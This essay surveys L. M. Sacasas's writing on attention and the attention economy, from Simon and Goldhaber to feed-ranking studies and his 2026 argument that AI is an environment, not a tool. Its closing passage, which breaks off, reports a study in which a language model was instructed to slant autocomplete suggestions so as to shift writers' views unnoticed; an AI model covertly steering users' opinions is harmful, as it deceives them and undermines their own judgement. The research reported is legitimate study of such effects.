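# L. M. Sacasas on attention, agency and the attention economy

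## Sacasas and the idea of an attention economy

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas writes The Convivial Society, a newsletter on technology, culture and the moral life, and is the executive director of the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, Florida. He has written about attention repeatedly since at least 2015. Much of what people now write about attention starts from the attention economy, which is the buying and selling of people's attention and the competition for it, mostly funded by advertising. Sacasas accepts that this trade exists but rejects its premise that attention is a resource. He thinks this mistake deprives people of some of their agency, meaning their power to direct their own attention, judgement and action toward what they think good. There is a serious argument for the view he rejects, and his essays are hard to follow without knowing it.

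### From theology to technology

In an interview with Davis, the editor of the magazine Wayfare, Sacasas traced his interest in technology to his graduate studies in theology. He had read *The Way of the (Modern) World* by the sociologist Craig Gay, who asks why so many Christians live as though they did not believe. Gay answers that economic, political and technological structures shape people's habits and assumptions, whatever they profess. After reading the book, Sacasas turned to Lewis Mumford, Hannah Arendt, Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul. He then started a blog, The Frailest Thing, whose title comes from Pascal's remark about the life that stands between us and heaven or hell. The blog later became the newsletter, which has never been his day job. He was associate director of the Gainesville centre in 2022, when Illing interviewed him about attention for the podcast The Gray Area,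 and has since become the centre's executive director.

The newsletter's name alludes to two books. From Ellul, the French author of *The Technological Society*, Sacasas takes a harsh criticism of the way modern technological society orders people's lives. From *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), by the historian and social critic Ivan Illich, he takes an alternative, in which tools and institutions stay at a human scale so that people can master them and rely on one another. Talking with Sam in *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, Sacasas gives the example of finding one's way around a city. People who use a map and compass develop their own skill, whereas GPS is quicker but leaves many people unable to manage without it.

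Sacasas uses the phrase "attention discourse" for the books, essays and talks about attention and distraction in the digital age. In *Attention Stuffed*, Barba-Kay (2025) names Johann Hari, Cal Newport, Nicholas Carr, Tim Wu, Jenny Odell and Jonathan Haidt among the genre's many writers, and teases them all for their stock quotations and home remedies. Worry about distraction is older than the internet, but the idea that attention is scarce in the economist's sense has a more specific origin.

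### Simon on what information uses up

Herbert Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978 for his work on how organisations make decisions. His talk "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", which Sacasas dates to a conference in 1969, appeared in print in 1971. Simon began with a story about neighbours who bought their daughter a pair of rabbits. The neighbourhood soon had plenty of rabbits and therefore little lettuce. He compared this to information, which uses up the attention of the people who receive it. The talk's famous line is "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the words that follow it, about the need to allocate attention efficiently among everything that might consume it.

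Simon also argued that most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it. He urged his friends to work out what the New York Times cost them, including their reading time. He said the result usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the paper costs $3 and takes forty minutes to read, and that the reader values an hour at $30. The reading time then costs $20, far more than the paper itself. By the same accounting, a free website can be expensive because it takes time to read.

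Simon was mainly concerned with firms and government offices. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, highlights the story of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The office bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the minister and his staff could read any faster. Simon proposed judging an information system by how much information it keeps away from people. In a passage that *Information and Attention* quotes, he says a good system should condense what it receives into something "that demands fewer hours of attention than the input".

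Simon's argument that attention is scarce doesn't require people to have less of it than they used to. Scarcity here is best understood in terms of hours. Suppose a woman is awake for sixteen hours a day and spends two of them on a feed. At twenty seconds a post, she sees 360 posts. Now suppose the supply of posts grows, and a thousand people with the same habits draw on the same pool.

| Posts a day | Share she can read at 20 seconds each | Seconds per post if she looks at all of them | Average readings per post, 1,000 readers |
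|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 100% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 3,600 | 10% | 2 | 100 |
| 36,000 | 1% | 0.2 | 10 |

Her two hours are the same in every row. Even if she gave the feed her whole waking day, she would get through only 2,880 posts, fewer than the second row contains. So each post she reads now takes the place of another she might have read, and that forced choice is all an economist means by scarcity. The last column shows the writers' side. The thousand readers supply 360,000 readings a day however many posts there are, and once they have no time to spare, a writer who gains a reading takes it from another writer. Writers would therefore compete for attention even if nobody had designed an addictive app.

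This arithmetic assumes that she wants to read more than she has time for. If she opened the feed only to read ten messages from friends, she would finish in under four minutes however much the feed contained, and her attention would not be scarce.

Counting attention in hours also leaves out a good deal, as Karl Deutsch, one of Simon's discussants, saw. He divided attention into a chain of operations: noticing that something deserves a look, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying out the response and learning from the result. Someone who spends twenty seconds on a post may do the first two and none of the rest. The hours people have limit how much attention they can give, but the number of hours is little guide to how they use it. Another panellist, Martin Shubik, warned that the best information system need not be the one that processes the most data. For example,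 an investor who receives every footnote of a company's accounts but understands none of them is easier to swindle.

### Goldhaber and Hayes

Michael Goldhaber, whom the columnist Charlie Warzel called "the internet prophet you've never heard of" in 2021, extended the argument from the office to the web at a conference on the economics of digital information in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 1997. He told the audience that the conference had the wrong title. He argued that economies are organised around what is scarce, and information online is so abundant and can be shared at so little cost that it cannot be the basis of the new economy. Attention flows the other way, from readers to writers, and there is never enough of it. *The Attention Economy*, the published version of the talk, concludes that an economy based on attention is the natural one for the internet.

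*The Attention Economy and the Net* (Goldhaber, 1997), the draft of the talk, argues that technology could not relieve the shortage of attention. Its reasoning is that people want attention from someone who understands them, and anyone able to understand them must be a good deal like them and will want attention back. A computer that could really attend to people would therefore add as much to the demand for attention as to the supply. Chatbots raise some doubt about this argument, since they respond at length and ask for very little in return, though a defender of Goldhaber can reply that responding is not the same as attending.

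Goldhaber also treated attention as a form of wealth. Someone who has it can pass it on, as the chair of a meeting does when introducing a speaker. It also lasts, because an audience that has listened once remembers the speaker and listens more readily the next time. Attention brings in money, which is why film stars are rich. He thought money was much worse at buying attention, because no fee would get a roomful of people to listen closely to a reading of the phone book. He therefore predicted that money would slowly lose its function and that the desire for it would fade.

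That last prediction failed badly. The companies that gained most from attention on the web sold it for money. The point about the phone book has held up much better and helps explain how those companies work. An advertiser who pays for a place on a screen buys a chance at someone's attention, and somebody still has to make the screen worth looking at.

The most developed recent version of the economic view is *The Sirens' Call* by the American television host Chris Hayes, published on 28 January 2025 according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Sirens' Call*. Hayes holds that attention has become the most valuable resource of the age and that it is also "the very thing that makes us human", a phrase quoted in Ever Not Quite's *If Your Attention Isn’t a Resource, What Is It?*. The publisher's description, on Apple Books' page for *The Sirens' Call*, compares what is happening to attention now with what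 happened to labour in the nineteenth century. People had always worked, but industrial employers turned working time into something they could buy by the hour, and workers' own effort came to seem like somebody else's property.

This position is harder to attack than Simon's or Goldhaber's, because Hayes can agree that attention is intimate and part of what makes a life human, and still insist that firms extract and sell it. He uses "resource" to describe something that has been going wrong, but Sacasas still rejects the word. Some claims made in discussing the book go further than its argument supports. Roberts (2025), in *Chris Hayes on the attention economy*, introduces the thesis by calling attention the central commodity of the modern economy, one that has "eaten the real economy". Attention's scarcity alone is not enough to establish this, since many scarce things are not central to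 the economy.

### How a platform turns attention into money

An advertising-funded platform is free to use and makes its money by showing ads to its users, who also supply most of the posts, usually without pay. The platform has far more material than it can show someone who opens the app, so it needs a recommendation system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or share.

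The software first gathers a pool of candidate posts. It then uses the past behaviour of the user and of similar users to estimate how likely she is to respond to each post in various ways, and combines these estimates into a score. Suppose a platform counts a like as one point and a share as ten. A friend's photograph with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A cooking video with a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a share scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so it ranks above the photograph. The company chooses these weights, and could rank the photograph first by giving likes more weight, even if the predictions stayed the same.

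The platform leaves slots for advertisements between the posts, and advertisers bid for them, often in an automatic auction that takes a fraction of a second. The winner pays each time the advertisement is shown or clicked. The platform records what the user lingered on and skipped, and uses the record to improve its next guesses about both posts and advertisements. It usually keeps this data and sells the placement, which is worth more because of the data, though critics often describe this as selling people's data.

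Each user brings in only a small sum. Suppose the woman in the earlier example, who sees 360 posts a day, is shown an advertisement after every nine, or forty a day. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand showings, the platform earns 20 cents a day from her. If a better ranking keeps her there for another half hour, she sees ninety more posts and ten more advertisements, which earn another 5 cents. With a million users like her, the improvement brings in $50,000 a day. These figures are invented and ignore the time the advertisements themselves take up, but they show why a company would put a great deal of engineering into keeping people on its platform for another half hour.

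The arrangement has benefits. *Attention economy*, an explainer from the Swiss bank UBS, points out that it has paid for services that cost users no money and has let small businesses and individual creators reach audiences they could not reach before. Someone also has to sort 36,000 posts, and few people would want to do it by hand.

Simon might even have recognised the recommendation system as the filter he was asking for. It takes in thousands of posts and withholds nearly all of them, so its output takes far less time to get through than its input would. But Simon also wanted such systems to reduce the time a manager spends receiving information, and the foreign minister's staff would have wanted him to finish his dispatches. A platform funded by advertising earns more when its users spend longer on it, so it has a reason to filter well but no obvious reason to let them finish.

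### Sacasas's main texts on attention, 2015–2026

- **March 2015:** "Spectrum of Attention", which Sacasas wrote in response to Alan Jacobs's *79 Theses on Technology*, for a seminar at the Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture. He later reposted it on his blog, which also carries a shorter undated piece, The Frailest Thing's *Social Media, Mass Society, and the Desire for Attention*.
- **2021:** "Your Attention Is Not a Resource", a reply to Warzel's column on Goldhaber.
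- **February 2022:** "Attending to the World" (Vol. 3, No. 2). The month is that of a forum thread sharing the essay, Nevilledog's *Attending to the World* (2022).
- **Autumn 2022:** "The Pathologies of the Attention Economy". The audio version, in the podcast feed of Sacasas, *The Convivial Society*, bears the date 7 October and describes the written essay as recent.
- **22 June 2026:** "Your AI Is Not a Tool" (Vol. 7, No. 5), in which Sacasas (2026), in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, turns from feeds and phones to AI.

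## Is attention a resource or a moral capacity?

In his 2021 essay "Your Attention Is Not a Resource", Sacasas mainly disagrees with his fellow critics of the attention economy. He thinks they concede too much when they complain, as most do, that companies extract something scarce and valuable from their users. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily's *Technology challenges us to assert our human values* reprints, he writes that to call attention a resource is "to grant and even encourage its commodification". Once people accept that attention is scarce, he adds, a competitive market in it inevitably follows.

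Calling attention a resource may not encourage people to exploit it, since people also call rivers and forests resources when they want to protect them. Simon argues that the competition for readers comes from a shortage of time, so changing the word wouldn't end it. Sacasas therefore has to challenge the idea of scarcity as well as the word, and he draws on Illich to do so.

### Values and the good

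Illich counted scarcity among what he called "certainties", beliefs so familiar that people mistake them for facts of nature. He disliked even the word "values". Someone who talks about values, he said, treats thoughts and time as limited means that could serve several ends, and so "incorporates himself in a sphere of scarcity". That person has to rank values and decide how much thought and time each gets. Illich preferred to speak of the good, meaning whatever fits a particular situation. A person recognises that fit, and acting on it is more like answering a call than applying a rule.

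In an example from The Hedgehog Review (2015), Chad Wellmon's son keeps interrupting him with questions about the Turing test. If Wellmon thinks of himself as a manager handing out units of attention, the questions distract him from whatever he has budgeted for. He could instead take them as a chance to engage with something outside his own head. An economist would not be wrong to say that the boy's questions have then moved up his father's ranking of priorities, but Illich worries that a father who comes to see his own evenings that way may be slower to notice that his son wants him.

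Sacasas concludes that people have "exactly as much attention as we need at any given moment", provided that they also know what it would be good for them to do. (Roughly) Daily's summary leaves out this proviso, which makes Sacasas sound as though he thought nobody was ever short of time. On his account, someone who scrolled through a whole evening had enough attention but lacked a clear idea of what to do with it.

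### Weil's waiting

Sacasas's own account of attention starts from Simone Weil (1909–1943), the French philosopher, activist and mystic. In her 1942 essay on the right use of school studies, Weil argued that a pupil who spends an hour on a geometry problem and fails to solve it has not wasted the hour. According to a study guide from Baylor University (2022), she thought that ordinary school work, done in the right spirit, develops the same attention that becomes prayer when a person directs it toward God.

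For Weil, a pupil paying attention should keep what she knows within reach, look at the problem and wait, without grabbing the first answer that occurs to her. Weil blamed most mistakes in translation and geometry on that kind of haste. Her account emphasizes the link between "attention" and the related French verb *attendre*, "to wait". Attention in this sense differs from the concentration teachers usually demand, and New Oxford Review's *Paying Attention* cites her warning, in *Gravity and Grace*, against confusing attention with "stiffening our muscles".

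The same patience serves other people. Weil thought that loving a neighbour means being able to ask "What are you going through?" and to wait for the answer instead of supplying it. A teacher quotes her question in Attention's *Written Commentaries*. In an April 1942 letter to the poet Joë Bousquet, she called attention "the rarest and purest form of generosity", a line Sacasas quotes so often that he jokes about it. The letter is on the reading list for Vox's *The power of attention in a world of distraction*. In Hope in Source's *Attending to Silence* (2021), Sacasas gives the example of two people sitting together in grief, one of whom communicates love without saying anything. He thinks this takes some virtue, because most people would rather be heard than listen.

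He had already turned the idea into an account of freedom in *Attention, Austerity, Freedom*, published in The Convivial Society in mid-2020. He agrees with the novelist David Foster Wallace that the really important kind of freedom involves attention, discipline and the ability to care for other people "in myriad petty, unsexy ways every day". A man who can't keep his mind on a friend's bad news is not free to be a good friend, even if nobody is stopping him. Sacasas writes that when something hijacks people's attention, caring badly for themselves, their neighbours and the world is a greater danger than never finishing *War and Peace*. He says he often attends to things he knows he shouldn't, and he blames conditioning that he accepted "more or less willingly".

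In the 2020 essay, Sacasas also limits the value of attention, calling it "an instrumental and penultimate good", worth having only so far as it unites people to something better. A confidence trickster can attend closely to a widow with savings, but on this view his attention has no merit because of what it serves. Weil might deny that he is attending at all, since he only looks for what he can use. So attention is a moral capacity in the sense that people need it to care well, but even close attention doesn't guarantee that they care for anyone.

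This makes the title of the 2021 essay hard to defend literally. Something that serves many ends, and that people can waste, is a resource in the dictionary sense, and Sacasas himself writes of attention "misdirected or squandered". His claim has to be narrower. He can say that attention is not a stock of identical units that a company could take from one person and give to another with nothing lost. ArtsJournal's *We Measure Attention* (2018) summarises an Aeon essay that makes a similar distinction without theology. People attend to get things done, but they can also attend with no agenda, open to whatever they find.

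### Learning to see

Treating attention as a stock of units would also leave out the body. In the 2021 interview, Sacasas says that when people try to pay attention, they almost picture themselves closing their eyes and thinking very hard. He would rather begin with the senses, which people can train. A painter, a scientist and a baseball player have each learned to see things that other people look at but miss. In The Frailest Thing's *Spectrum of Attention*, a hiker steps on a stone without thinking about it, while a geologist may stop to study it. Past experience has prepared each of them to respond as they do.

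His best example comes from Jennifer Roberts, an art historian at Harvard, who tells her students to sit in front of one painting for three hours before they write about it. As Sacasas retells it, students report noticing one thing after ten minutes and another only after an hour. Roberts tried the exercise herself on John Singleton Copley's portrait of a boy with a pet squirrel, and took nine minutes to notice that the boy's ear has the same shape as the ruff of fur on the squirrel's belly.

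This is a teacher's report about students who had an essay to write. It makes it plausible that a person can look straight at something for several minutes without seeing it, but it is not evidence that looking at a Copley painting for three hours makes anyone a better neighbour. Sacasas's other example is weaker, as he partly admits. Early in the pandemic, many people said they were hearing the birds for the first time. He wonders how much of this was due to a change in their attention, but there was also much less traffic.

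In August 2024 he took the idea further in his essay "If Your World Is Not Enchanted, You're Not Paying Attention". In a line quoted in Mockingbird's *Only Ever Haunted*, he writes that enchantment "is just the measure of the quality of your attention". He emphasizes habit, whereas the familiar story is that modern science and industry emptied the world of meaning and magic. People who lose the habit of patience come to see only "a mute accumulation of inert things" to use or consume, and then have even less reason to look carefully. Carrigan (2024), in *The moral force of attention and its psychic foundations*, approves and adds that how much people find in the present also depends on how they have absorbed their past.

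If enchantment is "just" a measure of how well people attend, then nobody can look at the world fairly and find it dull or horrible, because Sacasas could always attribute that to poor attention. But a nurse on a burns ward may pay superb attention and find very little enchanting. A safer claim is that people who attend carelessly miss much of what is there.

Sacasas's New Year 2026 essay in The Convivial Society, "Waiting Is a Revelation", returns to the French verb *attendre* ("to wait"). It compares Amazon's plan to pilot half-hour deliveries in Philadelphia and Seattle with the six to eight weeks that mail orders took when he was younger, and with Advent, the Christian season of waiting before Christmas. He wants to present waiting as something that can give life. Readers took up his phrase "waiting on rather than waiting for" in the comments. Waiting for a parcel ends when it arrives,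 but waiting on a person or a landscape means staying until there is something to see. Few poor people would call their compulsory waiting a spiritual exercise, and one reader noted, as Sacasas had, that they do far more of it than the rich, in laundromats and public clinics.

Sacasas relies on Weil's authority, and he knows that she overstates things. He has said that one of her lines "cries out for qualifications". A reader replied, fairly, that an unknown writer would not get the same indulgence for writing like that.

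### Whether finite lives make attention scarce

Weil's line about generosity poses a problem for the 2021 essay. Giving attention is generous largely because the giver could have done something else with the time, and Wallace speaks of sacrifice. If people always have as much attention as they need, it is hard to see what they are sacrificing.

A reader named Bryan argued in the comments at Ever Not Quite that waking hours are limited, and that even in an ideal world there might be more things worth attending to than anyone had time for. On this view, advertisers worsen a shortage they did not create.

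Sacasas doesn't deny that lives are finite. In the 2020 essay he says that the infinite scroll tempts people to become "gluttons of the hyperreal", and that they neither can nor should attend to it all. The image of gluttony suggests how he could defend the proviso. A diner at a buffet of forty dishes can eat only one dinner, but his stomach is too small only if he thinks he ought to try everything. Likewise, the woman with 36,000 posts in her feed is short of attention only if she wants to read more of them than she has time for. How scarce attention is depends on what people want, and Sacasas, following Illich, thinks modern institutions create many of those wants.

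That answer works well for feeds but much less well for people. Suppose two frightened patients call at the same moment for a nurse who is alone on the ward, and she goes to the one in more danger. She has done what it was good for her to do, so by the proviso she had all the attention she needed, yet the other patient was left alone. Together the patients needed more attention than she had, and making up the difference would have taken a second nurse rather than more discernment on her part.

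Finding out what it would be good to do also takes attention. The nurse has to look at both patients before she can choose between them, and a man with a hundred unread messages must open some of them to learn which matter. When people are short of attention, they may fail to meet the proviso because they don't have enough to find out what would be good to do.

The claim that survives is about conduct: nobody has a duty to pay attention to more than she can. This is true and should relieve anyone who feels guilty about unread news. It is also compatible with everything Simon said about scarcity.

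### Polanyi's fictitious commodity

In the essay that prompted Bryan's comment, published in Ever Not Quite on 20 January 2026, Patrick tries to keep Sacasas's insight while accepting that the market has a legitimate role. He says that Sacasas gave him the first really clear discussion he had found of what is wrong with calling attention a resource. He adds an idea from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who in *The Great Transformation* (1944) distinguished ordinary commodities, which people produce to sell, from "fictitious" ones such as labour and land. People work whether or not there is a labour market. Oil also existed before anyone traded it, but it lay underground and played no part in social life. Labour and land were already part of society when the market reached them, and Polanyi warned that leaving them entirely to the market would end in "the demolition of society".

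Attention fits this description well. A platform can sell it at a definite price, but it is a "fictitious" commodity because people never produced it for sale. This repairs the weakest step in Sacasas's argument, because the critics' choice of word matters less. It also suggests a different remedy, which is regulation. English mill owners did not turn labour into a commodity by describing it wrongly, and workers won shorter days partly through factory laws, which had to count the hours. A legislature could similarly limit the time children spend on platforms, or the techniques platforms use on them, without assuming that a child's attention can be fully measured in minutes.

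Ever Not Quite makes a more philosophical argument. It rejects Hayes's claim that attention is both a resource and the thing that makes us human, saying it "can't be both at the same time". Polanyi's own example counts against this. When a nurse sells her shift by the hour and comforts a patient during it, her work is both a commodity and an act of care. The essay's objection to Simon, that attention is scarce only relative to the needs of information, is also weak. A scholar with forty relevant books and one month to read them is short of attention for her own purposes.

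### Doubts about the concept and the genre

Sam Jennings, an American writer in London, doubts that the concept of attention is worth saving. In UnHerd, Jennings (2026) traces the "attention span" to twentieth-century laboratory experiments, often funded by advertisers or the military, in which people pressed a button when they heard a sound or watched a radar screen. He thinks people who now worry about their attention have unknowingly adopted this narrow idea. He never mentions Sacasas. He is criticizing *Attensity!*, the manifesto of the Friends of Attention, who agree with him about the laboratory experiments. In an extract at e-flux (2026), they tell readers that "everything you think you know about attention is wrong". Jennings objects that they then propose a "gym for the mind", and that people who exercise their attention there will still be thinking about themselves.

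The history does little to weaken Sacasas's position, because he took his concept from Weil, not from the radar operators. Augustine was already writing about *intentio* and *attentio* around the year 400. The remark about the gym is more damaging, since Sacasas compares training perception to training athletes. Jennings, drawing on the novelist Joshua Cohen, advises people to stop studying their attention and read real literature. Sacasas ought to agree if attention is only a penultimate good, but he may need the reminder, since he describes himself at The Convivial Society as "fated" to keep returning to the subject.

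Barba-Kay's April 2025 essay in Dissent does not include Sacasas in its list of the genre's authors either, and its main criticism hardly applies to him. Barba-Kay observes that everyone agrees there is a problem but each proposes a different solution, such as better laws, ethics pledges for engineers, or ownership for TikTok's users of their own digital identities. He thinks they disagree about what the problem is. Even if people read less deeply than they did, a critic needs a view about how to live to say what is wrong with that. Compact's *On ‘Attention Capitalism’* criticizes Hayes on the same point. It questions his right to begrudge people their choices and points out that he falls back on family life when he needs an example of something better than the phone.

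Sacasas does at least say that attention has a purpose, but Illich's idea of the good as "what fits the situation" will not settle many arguments. Suppose a wife thinks the evening calls for following the news of a war, and her husband thinks it calls for playing with the children. Illich's idea gives them no method for deciding, and he would probably have said that anyone who demands a method has gone back to ranking values.

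### How much depends on religion

Bryan also objected, more sharply, that saying people have as much attention as they need "assumes something like a kind of divine beneficence," since someone must have arranged the world so that a complete good life fits into the hours available. Patrick replied that the essay is certainly rooted in Christian virtue ethics, but that Bryan might depart from it less than he expected.

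Much of the account does stand without God. Roberts's students don't need religious belief to see more in the third hour than in the first. Iris Murdoch, who took the idea of attention from Weil but did not believe in a personal God, gives the moral part a secular basis, and her essay "The Idea of Perfection" is on the reading list for Sacasas's Vox interview. In Murdoch's example, a woman thinks her son's wife is common and childish. She makes herself look again, more fairly, and comes to find the girl fresh and spontaneous. The mother-in-law's manners were perfect from the start, so only her view of the girl changes. An atheist can also accept the modest version of the proviso, that nobody has to attend to more than she can.

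A believer may find consolation in trusting that the patient whom the nurse could not reach was not simply abandoned, but the proviso doesn't show this. Sacasas also goes beyond the secular argument when he writes about gifts. In the 2020 essay he quotes the poet Czesław Miłosz on the wonder of suddenly grasping that a tree or a man exists and might not have. An unbeliever can feel that wonder, but calling life a gift, as Sacasas does, suggests that somebody gave it. Illich went further and held the medieval doctrine that the good is "convertible with being", meaning that whatever exists is good in so far as it exists. People who believe this have a reason to expect that they will find something worth the wait if they attend patiently. Without that doctrine, people can still wait and look, but sometimes they will find nothing worth the wait.

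## What feeds and AI systems do to attention and agency

If attention is a form of freedom, as Sacasas thinks, people can lose some of that freedom without anyone forcing them to do anything. In a 2020 essay in The Convivial Society, he blames conditioning for his own lapses of attention, but adds that nobody coerces him, "strictly speaking". He compares his surroundings to "an elaborate Skinner box", after the cage in which B. F. Skinner trained animals to press a lever for food. A rat in such a box presses the lever because doing so has brought food before, not because anything forces it to.

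Sacasas's main example is the infinite scroll, a page that loads more posts whenever a user nears the bottom. Unlike a newspaper, a feed has no last page where the reader has to decide what to do next. He says it promises "an experience of limitlessness", in which there is always more to see and much of it seems urgent. He regards doomscrolling as a new form of acedia, the old vice of spiritual listlessness.

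Sacasas writes about what feeds are like to use and has little to say about ranking algorithms. In the same essay he declines to discuss platforms designed for compulsive use because, he argues, they matter only if people's attention ought to be somewhere else. This leaves him open to the reply that he may scroll because he enjoys it and only disapproves afterwards. Researchers can look into this by comparing people's "revealed preferences" (what they click on and share) with their "stated preferences" (what they say they want).

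### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose with those in a newest-first feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side.

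*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* proposes a mechanism for something similar on X (formerly Twitter). X's algorithm amplified engaging posts that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. The proposed explanation is that Democrats reply to posts they object to, the software treats each reply as a sign of interest, and they then see more such posts. Nobody has yet tested this causally. If the explanation is right, it is a good description of attending to what one knows one shouldn't, because people who stop to argue with posts they despise help bring more of them into their feeds.

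*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to arrange feeds for themselves. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Suppose a woman picks her five favourites from twenty posts. A random shuffle would usually put one or two of them in the top five. An engagement ranking that does worse than the shuffle places the posts she wants lower than chance would. The young adults' feeds also contained about as much from across the political divide as the engagement feed did, which is mildly reassuring to anyone who fears that people will shut out their opponents when they choose for themselves.

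People find it hard to say what they want, though. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed some participants about what they wanted from a feed. Of these, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. Among participants who set out their wishes by a structured manual method, the figures were 33%, 28% and 37%, which show no reliable preference for either feed.

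The studies support Sacasas's complaint that what holds people's attention is often not what they would choose on reflection. A defender of engagement ranking can reply that people flatter themselves when asked, requesting long articles and then watching cooking videos. No doubt some do, but a smoker who asks for help quitting can mean it and still light a cigarette. The studies measured what feeds contain and which feeds people prefer, so they don't test Sacasas's greater fear that scrolling leaves people less able to attend to anything else.

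### From tools to environments

Sacasas already doubted in 2020 that better owners or rules would fix the platforms. He quoted Illich's remark that as long as people condemn the Ford Motor Company only for making Ford rich, they can go on believing that the same factory could make the public rich. Sacasas suggested substituting Mark Zuckerberg for Henry Ford, since the harm might be essential to the technology and not a result of who runs it. The feed experiments count somewhat against this, because when researchers changed only the ranking, people saw different things and in some cases liked them better.

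In June 2026 Sacasas applied the same suspicion to AI, objecting to the phrase "just a tool" and the advice that usually follows it, that what matters is how people use it. He writes that he can pick up a tool and put it down, but "the environment absorbs me ...", a point he applies to digital media in general. He argues that smartphones and social media were a nearly twenty-year experiment on a whole society and changed "even the most vigilant and virtuous user". He is astonished that people now expect to be safe with AI as long as they learn to use it well.

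Sacasas takes his account of how this happens from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who compared the content of a medium to the meat a burglar brings to distract the watchdog. While people discuss whether the content is any good, the medium alters their "patterns of perception", and they don't resist because their attention is on the content. For example, a student who asks a chatbot to summarise every long article she has to read may get accurate summaries every time, yet after a year she may still find an ordinary page of prose unbearably slow.

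Sacasas takes a distinction between tools and systems from Illich. Late in life, Illich judged his earlier work inadequate because it had missed the shift from an age of tools to an age of systems in the middle of the twentieth century. Sacasas admits that Illich never developed this idea at length, but takes the difference to be that people can control a tool but can't get outside a system. By 1988 Illich wanted to study "what tools do to our perception", and in the 1990s he argued that instruments designed to extend the senses had made the senses useless. Sacasas's example of GPS fits the distinction between tools and systems well, since a driver can switch it off at any time and still depend on it.

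Sacasas gives two reasons for thinking that careful use is no protection. In the body of the essay, he argues that AI works on people "from the inside out", so a user checks its answers with the same judgement that it is changing. This is hard to test by asking users, because anyone who notices a change in himself confirms the theory, and Sacasas says that those who notice nothing are being naive. The second reason is in a footnote. Pascal thought the Stoics were wrong to imagine that people can always do what they can do once, and Sacasas applies this to advice about staying vigilant. Someone who gets forty answers a day from an AI system and checks 95% of them still lets two through unchecked every day, or more than 700 a year. This argument is more persuasive because it assumes only that people get tired.

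As evidence, Sacasas quotes a reader at a company with 600,000 staff, who said that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from "a merely safe one". He also cites a computer scientist he had lunch with, who could feel his own judgement shifting and saw harm to his junior colleagues. Sacasas calls the reader's report "anecdotal", and another explanation is that careful teams may have preferred safe options before they had AI.

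He also tries out the idea that AI is a "denial-of-service attack on the human psyche". Such an attack floods a website with so many requests that it can't respond to real visitors. Sacasas says this concerns how others use AI on people more than how people use it themselves, and the word "environment" fits best here. Suppose a manager used to receive 50 job applications and spent four minutes on each. If applicants with chatbots now send her 500, the same care would take more than 30 hours, even if she never uses a chatbot herself. But a denial-of-service attack works because a website's capacity is limited. The comparison therefore depends on attention being scarce, which Sacasas denied in 2021 when he wrote that people have as much attention as they need.

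### The case for keeping the word "tool"

The user Sacasas has in mind might be Steven Johnson, a prolific author. According to the podcast Future Around & Find Out, he is also co-founder and editorial director of NotebookLM, Google's AI research assistant. Johnson obviously has an interest in the matter, but his argument is good. He accepts that a student who hands a whole paper to an AI system gains little from it. *AI links, 6/21/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes passages in which he adds that working with index cards and the Dewey Decimal system was also mental labour, and that handing it to a search engine left people free for harder problems. AI can also give people more to think about, which he calls "cognitive uploading". He regularly shows NotebookLM a draft and asks, "what am I missing?" He recommends treating AI as "a researcher, tutor, and editor at your side".

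Sacasas has some reason to welcome this. He thinks attention is valuable because of what it unites people with. The podcast's notes mention Johnson's work on a book about the Gold Rush and his tens of thousands of saved quotations. A historian who spends less time searching for a half-remembered passage can spend more time studying the miners.

Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, takes a middle position. Leo denies that technology is neutral because it acquires "the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". Sacasas admires the encyclical but thinks this argument misses the point. He quotes Barba-Kay's reply that Leo has merely restated what people mean by neutrality, which is that technology can serve good or evil and it is up to us to decide well. Barba-Kay compares calling AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance to calling cocaine a valuable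 drug to be "snorted with a pinch of salt". He adds that a tool has a limited set of uses, whereas AI has as many as language does and changes how people choose.

The point about language is strong, but Barba-Kay is unfair to Leo. People who call a technology neutral usually mean that its effects depend on the user. Leo says they also depend on the people who design it and pay for it. A user can't undo a company's decision to count a share as ten likes, however carefully he uses the feed, and Leo directs attention to the company.

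One reader replied in the comments at The Convivial Society that he would keep calling AI a tool because the word "destroys the many myths" about it. He said companies invite him to think of AI as a friend or a conscious mind, and the word "tool" carries no pretense of friendship. But he doesn't think tools are neutral, because a violin develops the player's fingers and ear, while a machine that writes a poem on request develops very little. Another reader objected that "AI" covers both small programs that do one job and chatbots that flatter their users, and that the small programs really are tools.

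In a footnote, Sacasas quotes a further objection from the historian Leo Marx, "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Marx worried that people who treat technology as an independent force stop holding anyone responsible for it. Sacasas disagrees with Marx about how much power things have, but the warning applies to his own term, "environment." If a tool is defective, people can sue its maker, but it is less clear whom they would sue over an environment.

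### Opinions that move unnoticed

Sacasas takes his reply to Steven Johnson from Charley Johnson's *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing*, which relies on two studies. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes the first, by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues. The researchers had 2,582 people write short essays on contested subjects in two online experiments. Some participants wrote alone, while others saw suggested phrases that the researchers had told a language model to slant.

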